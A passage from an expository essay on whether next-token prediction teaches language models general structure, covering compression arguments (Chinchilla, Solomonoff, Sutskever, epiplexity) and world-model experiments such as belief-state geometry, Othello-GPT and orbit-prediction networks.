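Chinchilla beat PNG, which reached 58.5% on images, and FLAC, which reached 30.3% on audio, although both formats were designed for those kinds of data. (The paper's abstract reports 43.4% for Chinchilla on images and 16.4% on speech, lower than the figures in its table, but the ranking is the same.) The model had almost certainly seen no images or audio in this form. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, since the model predicts the later bytes of a piece better after reading the earlier ones.

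This is good evidence that pretraining on text can produce a fairly general ability to find patterns, but weaker evidence about what causes that ability. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. It differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so if they are counted, compressing one gigabyte of text produces about 140 gigabytes. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would compress better than gzip only after about 580 gigabytes of similar text. The small transformer still beats gzip with its parameters counted, because they fill only a few megabytes. The best model size for compression grows with the amount of data.

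The decoder can also obtain the model without being sent its parameters. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's poor predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in the same way, so their networks stay identical, and use the improved predictions for the next batch. The length of the file is the length of the training program, which is short, plus the sum of the losses on each batch just before the network trained on it.

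Suppose a network with 1 billion parameters trains for one pass over 10 billion tokens, and its loss averages 3.3 bits per token over the run and ends at 3.0. The prequential file takes 33 billion bits. A two-part file, which stores the trained model and then the text encoded with it, would take 16 billion bits for the parameters, at 16 bits each, and about 30 billion for the text, about 46 billion in total. The prequential file is shorter, but decoding it requires repeating the entire training run.

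The 14,000% figure is therefore not evidence that large models fail to compress their training data. A parameter count can greatly exaggerate how much information a model has absorbed, and a single pass of pretraining with a low average loss is a way of compressing the training text.

### The argument from short descriptions to general ability

Theorists use Kolmogorov complexity to make precise the idea that the best explanation of some data is the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

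Ray Solomonoff had used the same idea for prediction. His predictor is a weighted average of every predictor that one can write as a program, in which a program q of length ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)):

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

Every term in the sum is positive, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

−log S(x) ≤ −log q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the text is. Over a million tokens, that is at most 0.001 bits per token. This holds even if nobody knows in advance which program is right. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to evaluate every possible program, and some of them never stop.

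In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Ilya Sutskever used these ideas to explain why pretraining helps with tasks it does not directly train for. He found this puzzling because developers optimise for predicting the data but care about a different objective. Let X be a large body of text and Y the data for some task. A good enough compressor given both will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so compressing them together should take no more space than compressing them separately. If X compresses to 100 megabytes, Y to 1, and the two together to 100.6, the 0.4 megabytes saved come from structure that X and Y share.

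Sutskever asked how anyone could know that they had extracted everything useful from X. He called the shortfall regret. The ideal compressor, which stores the shortest program for the data, has almost no regret, because its output is never longer than another compressor's output plus the length of the program that implements that compressor. He then proposed that gradient descent on a large neural network is a search over small programs, so larger networks come closer to this ideal. Joint compression fits ordinary training well, since adding Y to the training data just adds terms to the loss.

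The parts of this argument differ greatly in strength. A good compressor exploits shared structure almost by definition, but there may be no structure to share. Sutskever acknowledged that low regret means only that nobody could have got more from the data, which may be useless for the task. The ideal compressor provably has low regret, but the claim that gradient descent approximates it is a conjecture that faces several difficulties.

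Training does not search for the shortest program. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, and the loss does not penalise parameter values that take longer to describe. The shortest program for a text may also take enormously long to run, whereas a network does a limited amount of computation for each token. And gradient descent may never find a short program that the network could represent. The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* records another difference, raised by an audience member at the talk. The order of the data affects the training of a network but not Kolmogorov complexity.

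One reply is that training can yield a short description without searching for the shortest one. The length of a prequential file, which is a sum of the network's losses, measures how short that description is. If the network trains on each batch once, every loss in the sum comes from text it has not yet trained on. Low losses late in a run therefore show that the network generalises to new text of the same kind, but not that it will generalise to a different kind of task, which is what Sutskever wanted to explain.

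As a test, Sutskever cited OpenAI's 2020 work on networks trained to predict the next pixel of an image. As the networks got better at this, a simple classifier using their internal activations got better at identifying what was in the image. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the results came close to those of the best label-free methods of the time. This supports the link between prediction and useful features, but any theory in which prediction teaches useful features would predict the same result. Sutskever admitted that the argument still needed a lot of hand-waving, and that one can explain how GPT models behave without it, by saying that they learn the conditional distribution of text on the internet.

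Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey how limits on computing time affect these arguments. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to determine an object's complexity, such as whether a given string has a short program that also runs quickly. They conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity is an inadequate foundation for a theory of efficient learning, because a short description may exist that no one can find.

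Two results in the survey bear on Sutskever's conjecture. If an algorithm could efficiently continue every sequence as well as a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor, one-way functions would not exist. So if cryptography is secure, no training method can approach that predictor's performance on all data. But text written by people may be much easier to predict than the worst case. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that, up to a constant error, an efficient next-symbol predictor exists for a source exactly when short blocks of its output have short time-limited descriptions given the blocks before them. If batches of samples from the source have such descriptions, an efficient learner can find a predictor from samples. This links compressibility to learning, though the learner in the proof is not gradient descent on a transformer.

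### Asking models to write the program

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to do what the ideal compressor does and write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence of bytes. Some sequences came from audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Others came from random programs that Yoran and colleagues generated by combining simple operations such as counting, repeating and interleaving.

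On sequences of 128 bytes from natural sources, programs written by Llama-3.1-405B failed to reproduce the input about 78% of the time, and those by GPT-4o about 40% of the time. On the artificial sequences, which follow clear rules, the failure rates were about 67% for Llama-3.1-405B and 55% for GPT-4o. Even the correct programs were on average longer than gzip's version of the sequence. Yoran and colleagues checked a sample of these correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of the ones for natural data merely repeated the input in some form.

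They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million pairs of artificial sequences and the programs that generate them. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new artificial sequences, and those programs were little more than half as long as gzip's output. On natural data, at most 0.1% of its programs were correct.

The models in the test date from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The low scores on natural data may also reflect the lack of a short program to find. A program for 128 bytes of English has to contain everything it needs, while arithmetic coding lets the decoder use the model's knowledge of English without adding to the compressed length. The artificial sequences are more informative, because a short program did exist and the models often failed to find it. A model can therefore compress data very well through its predictions without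 being able to state the rule that generated the data, even when the rule is simple. This counts against treating low loss as evidence that a model has found something like the shortest program.

### Blurry copy or concentrate

In his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a very different conclusion from the link with compression. JPEG is a lossy image format, which saves space by permanently discarding detail. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps much of the information on the web but returns an approximation, and that its fluent grammar hides the loss. He compared its false statements to the errors of a Xerox photocopier whose compression method produced copies with sharp, readable but wrong numbers. He explained both as artefacts that appear when a compressor fills in what it has discarded.

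Sutskever and Chiang are talking about different parts of the same system. Arithmetic coding is lossless because the decoder has both the model and the compressed file. In the Chinchilla experiment, the decoder needs an 83-megabyte file in addition to the model to reproduce the gigabyte of Wikipedia exactly. A chatbot has only the model. It makes random choices where the decoder would read bits from the file, so its output resembles the training text but need not match it. The identity between loss and code length is therefore consistent with Chiang's description, and whether that description is a serious criticism depends on what the model has kept.

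*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, suggested a more favourable analogy. Manufacturers remove the water from orange juice to make concentrate, and customers add it back. On this view, training removes the randomness from human writing and keeps the structure, and sampling adds randomness back.

Much of the exact wording of an answer is dispensable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely before compressing them. This reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size, roughly half the size reached by compressing the originals directly. They also found that picking the most compressible of several answers did not lower quality on coding and mathematics problems.

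Compression works less well for facts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treated a trained model as the first part of a two-part file and asked what a model of limited size should store. It should store grammar first, because grammar saves bits in every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones. Whatever does not fit stays in the second part. They then trained networks of different sizes on data about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The small networks learned only the facts about the most frequent individuals. Each network gave false answers about individuals who appeared less often than a certain threshold, which depended on the network's size, even after ample training.

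A person's date of birth isn't random to a reader, but a network with no room to store it has to predict it as if it were random. Chiang's photocopier is a good analogy for that case but a poor one for a rule such as addition, because storing the rule takes less space than storing the examples and also gives the right answer for new ones.

### Structure that a limited predictor can extract

Code length adds up things of very different value. A string of random digits and a chapter of a textbook might need the same number of bits, but only the chapter has much to teach. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to separate the two. Take all programs P that can calculate the probability of data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

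|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the expected length of the data when encoded with that program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with limited computing time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to it.

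Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that gives every digit the same probability. A string like 010101… has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and a short key produce all of it. But a predictor that lacks the key and cannot work it out in the time available has to treat the output as random, so the output's time-bounded entropy is high and its epiplexity is close to zero.

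Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simplest estimate, a heuristic, is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. In the earlier example, where the loss averaged 3.3 bits over 10 billion tokens and ended at 3.0, that area is 3 billion bits. A more rigorous method usually gives figures several times smaller, though it tends to rank datasets in the same order.

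They applied the measure to cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and then stayed flat. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, the loss did not fall. Under rule 54, it kept falling slowly, so epiplexity was high. Each rule is a table of eight entries, so all three are equally short to write down, but they gave the models very different amounts to learn.

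Finzi and colleagues argue that a model can learn more structure than the process that produced its data contains, even though the loss is lowest when the model matches the training distribution. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, whose single short rule produces stable blocks, oscillators, and "gliders" that travel across the grid. With unlimited time, a predictor can work out the grid's state after a great many steps by applying the rule over and over. A predictor without enough time for that does better if it learns what kinds of object appear, how fast each moves and what happens when they collide. Encoding that knowledge takes a much longer program than encoding the rule.

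The best probabilities are still those of the training distribution, but a limited predictor may need a larger program to approximate them than the one that generated the data.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. Their experimental evidence comes from rule 54, where they compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a threshold, the step-by-step network did better, and both its total description and its epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned the short rule. The curves fit the account of the Game of Life, but they measure only how much the networks learned, so they don't show whether any network represents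 gliders.

A second experiment is easier to interpret. A program generated the data by choosing each symbol at random, using a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other one. The network's input was part of the table, followed by the symbols. To predict well, it had to read the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones from the symbols so far. The trained network reached a loss that requires both skills, even though the generating program had the whole table and never had to estimate anything. Sutskever has made the same point about murder mysteries. The author can choose the culprit before writing the clues, but a model that predicts the name at the end has to work it out from the clues.

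Both experiments support a modest form of the world-modelling reading, in which limited computing power can force a predictor to learn regularities that appear nowhere in the generating program. But they also suggest that the predictor may learn a useful summary of the process, such as a list of moving objects, rather than the process itself.

Epiplexity may also help explain why text is such good training material. In Finzi and colleagues' estimates, web text had more of it than chess games or images at the same computing budget, and over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. They also trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final board either before or after the moves. The board-first data was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained on board-first data solved chess puzzles about as well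 as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The networks with the higher loss thus transferred better, which counts against the view that ability simply follows from loss. This result does not refute the compression reading's prediction about models with equal losses on the same text, because the two groups of networks predicted different texts. High epiplexity does not guarantee transfer either, because epiplexity counts all the structure a model has learned, whether or not it is useful for a later task.

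## Experiments in which the world behind the data is known

Ilya Sutskever argues for the world-modelling reading on the grounds that text reflects the events, people and purposes that led someone to write it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes this intuition as natural but not formal. It is hard to test on human text, because nobody can write down the reality behind a web page and compare it with a network's internal representations.

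Researchers therefore use sequences from a process that they built or understand completely. They train a small network on the sequences alone and then look inside it for a representation of the process.

### Belief states

A process that produces a sequence is always in some definite state, but a predictor sees only the output and has to infer the state from it. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before the first toss, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. If the first toss is a head, the probability that this is the heads-heavy coin rises to 0.9, and the best forecast of another head is

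0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After two heads, the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy one is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 0.89. A model faces the same kind of problem when it reads the opening of a web page and has to judge whether the page comes from an encyclopaedia or a forum.

An ideal observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it gives to the hidden states after seeing the outputs so far. With two coins, it is a single number, the probability of the heads-heavy coin. A head and a tail cancel out, so "head, tail, head" leads to the same belief as a single head. Researchers can look for this pattern in a network, where different histories that support the same belief should produce the same internal state.

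In most processes the hidden state also changes over time. If b(i) is the observer's probability for state i and the next token is x, the new probability for state j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

This is Bayes' rule, where P(x, j | i) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. P(x) is the sum of the numerator over every j, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As with the hidden table in Finzi and colleagues' experiment, only the predictor has to do this calculation, because the process just emits and moves according to its current state.

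A belief state also contains more than a forecast of the next token. One example in Shai and colleagues is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. Both should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that merged the two cases would predict the next digit equally well but the following one less accurately. If the theory is right, a network trained only to predict the next token should still represent the two cases differently.

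### The fractal in the activations

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Applying the update rule to every possible token sequence gives points that form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts an intricate shape that is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

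The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 activations in its residual stream after the last layer. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the correct beliefs. The activations reproduced the fractal when projected onto that plane.

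A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce its target shape, so the researchers ran several checks. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point, the regression put everything near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also sharpened gradually during training, as the loss fell.

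The researchers used a second process to test whether the network keeps information it does not need for the next prediction. This process emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The distances between these states in the network closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² (the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for) of 0.95. For differences in the next-digit forecast, the R² was only 0.31. So the network had learned distinctions that matter only for later digits. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

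The simple linear layout is a separate finding, because low loss does not require it. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this second process perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The layout therefore comes from how networks learn, and a study that looks only for linear patterns could miss a belief state stored in another way.

Later work from the same programme examines how real networks depart from the ideal observer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations (2025)* offers a theory of how attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, modifies ideal belief updating.

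In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the combined output of five independent processes. They gave each combination of outputs its own token, so the tokens themselves did not show that there were five processes. A predictor can track one joint belief about all five, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take 10 in total. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. By the end it took 11, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135.

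They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes come to depend on one another, and tracking each process separately no longer gives the best predictions. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded to more dimensions when the noise was heavy, but stayed close to the factored solution throughout when it was light. Training is evidently biased toward splitting a world into parts, even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate, and this inductive bias is not part of the loss.

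### Decoding a state and using it

The regression in these experiments is a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network's predictions may not depend on it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested for this dependence.

A probe can succeed even when the network makes no use of the quantity. The input may already determine the quantity, so that a flexible probe can compute it without the network's help. In a game with no hidden information, for example, a powerful enough probe could compute the position from a plain record of the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that even networks with random weights preserve enough of their input to give probes high scores. The network may also compute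 something else that happens to vary with the quantity, without using the quantity itself.

Changing the stored state and watching the output is a better test. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of processes that each take the other's output as input. They trained transformers on the combined sequence and found that linear probes could read a separate belief about each process almost perfectly. They then replaced the belief about one process in the activations with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. If the network uses that belief, its forecast should change to the one Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief.

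The forecast moved about 98% of the way. Blending the true belief with the substitute produced forecasts in between, which suggests that the network had learned how forecasts depend on beliefs rather than just memorising a list of cases. This fills the gap that the 2024 study left, at least for some processes. Ehrlich and colleagues also found processes where the substitution worked poorly, so researchers can sometimes read a belief without being able to steer it.

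### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips to the mover's colour any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the mover's. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which keep changing during the game.

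Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of Othello games that list only the squares played, such as D3 and then E3. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions (2026)*, the network was given no information about the rules or even the existence of a board, yet it learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly. Probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. The researchers then edited this internal representation of the board, for example by flipping one disc, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

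The intervention is stronger evidence than the original probes, which were nonlinear and so may have computed part of the board themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* raises this doubt in its account of the study. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed it in 2023, when they found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The first linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Changing the activations along the directions found by the new probes also changed the predicted moves.

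Garg has since measured how much of each probe's score comes from the transcript alone. The method compares the score with a floor, which is how well one can predict the target from some simple description of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one can predict it from the full input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is the accuracy of a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but never turns any over. It gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white gets 74%, so its share of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy is −0.3. This result is no evidence that the network tracks the flips, but a reader could not tell that from the 74% without knowing the floor. The linear probe for current player and opponent gets 99% against a floor of 81%, which recovers over 90% of the gap, so the network does track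 the flips.

Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the imitation reading. It was trained only to continue sequences of moves, but it developed a representation of the board and used it to choose legal moves. The evidence is less favourable on how complete and general that representation is.

### Good predictions from an incoherent world

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network's outputs describe a consistent world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed turns that exist. But two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the networks often allowed different ones. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the generated routes contained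 streets that do not exist. The networks also performed badly when a detour forced them off their usual route.

Nearly all the turns were legal, so a test of single predictions would have missed the problem. The belief-state theory concerns ideal predictors, so it does not rule out a network that is right almost everywhere but inconsistent in cases that rarely arise on ordinary routes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* what a trained network carries over to a new task. Their inductive bias probe examines which rule the network learns from a small set of examples, rather than its activations. Many rules fit a small set, so the one the network learns reveals its inductive bias.

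Their simplest case is a walk along a line with five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and the walker cannot step off either end. The researchers trained a network to predict the next token in such walks. They then gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled walks, and recorded its predictions for other walks. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that extrapolates by position should give the same label to walks that end in the same place, even if the steps differ. Across many sets of labels, its labels for walks that end in different places should differ about as often as chance implies.

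Vafa and colleagues scored both properties on a scale from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1, for a perfect one. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although its top prediction for the next token was always legal. Four recurrent and similar networks scored higher on both. In Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 respectively, and its top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time.

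The networks were more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves than positions that do not. On a line with five positions, the three in the middle all allow the same moves, and only the ends rule one out. The transformer also had more trouble telling apart Othello boards with the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 on those and 0.63 on boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, but was less reliable about the rest.

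This appears to contradict the fractal experiments, in which networks kept distinctions that the next token did not need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They trained their own Othello network and separated the training signal by source. The signal from the immediate next prediction pushed the network to encode the squares that affect the next legal moves, and had no detectable effect on the other squares. The signal for those other squares came from later predictions, which draw on activations at earlier positions in the game. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns about a square when that square affects the next move carries over to positions where it does not. As a result, probes could read the squares irrelevant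 to the next move, but less accurately than the relevant ones.

So the network does keep information about the whole board, but it represents some parts more weakly than others. The inductive bias probe measures which parts the network relies on most when it has only a few examples to learn from. In the same study, pretraining still helped with new tasks that depend on the board. When judging whether black or white had more discs, a pretrained transformer reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random parameters. Low scores on the inductive bias probe therefore do not mean that a network learned nothing about the world behind its data.

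### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

The most striking result in the 2025 study concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits ends up with something closer to Newton's law of gravitation, which relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them, than to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new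 solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

When the researchers applied the inductive bias probe, however, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravitation implied by the network's predictions. In the formula for one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's.

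A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the path alone might not reveal the force on the planet. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the only thing that varies along the orbit. The task was feasible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb for orbits, each of which works on some slice of the data.

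Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure depends on particular choices in the set-up, including the binning. A network initially treats 7,000 bins as unrelated symbols and has to learn from the data which of them are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the network from the 2025 study had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this inaccurately has little chance of calculating a force that depends on distance.

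They studied the effect of bin size on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, learning an equally good map with twice as many bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer, coarser bins are easier to learn but make each prediction less precise, so the best number of bins is neither very small nor very large, and it rises with the amount of data.

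The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead of bins and train it to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. This is no longer cross-entropy training. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from an inaccurate history. With a moderate amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best binned ones at every data size. Without noise, they did worse than the best binned ones when data was plentiful, which may be why the 2025 study had found that bins worked better.

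Neither change was enough to produce Newton's solution. Context length, the number of past positions the network receives as input, made the difference. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only those two, linear probes could recover the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999, and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Given a long history, the network apparently fits a curve to the past positions and continues it.

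Both networks learned from the same orbits with the same objective, so the objective alone did not determine which solution a network learned. Training for more accurate predictions might not have brought the network closer to Newton's laws, because the curve-fitting networks predicted more accurately. An estimate based on many positions is less affected by an error in any one of them than an estimate based on two.

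Planets in these simulations do move in ellipses, so a network that learns the ellipse has learned real structure, much as a predictor of the Game of Life might learn about gliders without learning the rule that produces them. The ellipse and the force law give different predictions only in situations such as a close encounter with a second star, where the force law still holds and the ellipse does not. The training data contained no such situations, so the loss could not favour the force law. Getting a predictor to learn the deeper law requires either data for which that law gives different predictions or an architecture biased towards it.

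The details of the results on forces and ellipses call for caution, because the networks were trained on squared error, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, and Liu and colleagues used probes without any intervention. In their set-up the force depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive as input. Some of the R² of 0.9 may therefore reflect the input rather than any calculation, which is the problem that Garg's floor addresses. The contrast between 0.9 and 0.999 is still informative because it reverses for the ellipse, but nobody has shown that the short-context network uses the force to make its predictions.

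### From toy worlds to human text

Experiments in toy worlds show that next-token training can produce a network that tracks the hidden state of a process and relies on it to make predictions, although the network never sees that state. Othello-GPT and the belief-state experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that predicting tokens can only teach surface patterns. Toy worlds also show that a network can predict almost perfectly without having a coherent or general model of the process, so we can't infer directly from a large model's low loss that it understands the world.

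These experiments cannot show how much of this happens in a model trained on human text. The networks in the 2024 belief-state study learned processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, from practically unlimited clean samples. Language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and must divide their capacity among many subjects. Shai and colleagues noted in that study that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model would have to compress it, and the theory does not yet predict which parts it would keep. The tendency to split a world into parts may help, since separate beliefs about the parts need far fewer dimensions than a joint belief.

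Text also leaves out most of what caused it. A transcript of an Othello game contains every move, but a news report of a negotiation contains little of what people said and almost nothing of what they thought. Ehrlich and colleagues found that such omissions can make the remaining sequence harder to track. When they removed one process's tokens in one of their experiments, the ideal belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the observer could no longer treat the two processes separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average, up from 16.

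Failures in toy worlds do not carry over simply to large language models either. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a large language model's training text includes Newton's law, worked examples and arguments about it. Vafa and colleagues tried three language models from 2025 on a small version of the force task. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, but did not say that those 10 numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models may have learned the law from text without connecting it to these numbers, so the result concerns how they extrapolate from unlabelled numbers more than what they learned from text. Language models have also improved a great deal since then.

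In large models, researchers mostly have to rely on probes for facts they can check, and Garg found that the published results vary widely in strength. One study reported that Meta's Llama-2 represents the locations of places around the world. The letters in a place's name predict its coordinates with an R² of 0.61, since names in the same region tend to look alike, but the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. For locations within New York City, the probes did no better than the names alone. Probes for a user's age, gender or education scored 94% to 98%, while a simple count of word sequences in the conversation scored 92% to 98%. The users were role-played and the text was written to reveal these attributes, so the scores are not enough to tell whether the model represents them.

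The best of these results comes from a probe trained to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. When tested on statements about how to translate Spanish words into English, it was right 97% of the time. A classifier that used only the wording of the statements did no better than chance on the translations, because wording that predicts truth in one subject doesn't predict it in the other. This is good evidence that the model represents something that true statements on different subjects have in common. Showing that the model uses this representation to predict text would require an intervention like the one on the Othello board.

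## Whether training on one token at a time teaches a model to look ahead

The taxi and orbit networks predicted nearly every next token correctly without learning a coherent street map or the law of gravitation. A transformer scored on one token at a time can still learn to prepare for later ones, because the loss on a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens. But on some tasks this signal fails to teach a network to plan, even when the plan is simple.

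### How a later loss reaches an earlier computation

In the text "They pay in yen, and their capital is Tokyo", the token after "yen" is a comma, which a model can predict without working out that the country is Japan. But attention lets the model use the activations at "yen" when it predicts "Tokyo", and that prediction is easier if those activations already identify Japan. Training calculates how each parameter affects the loss on "Tokyo", and this calculation runs back through attention to the computation at "yen". The resulting adjustment makes that earlier computation more useful for predicting "Tokyo".

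Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the whole adjustment as a sum. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ is the copy of the parameters that the network uses at position i, then

gradient = Σᵢ Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

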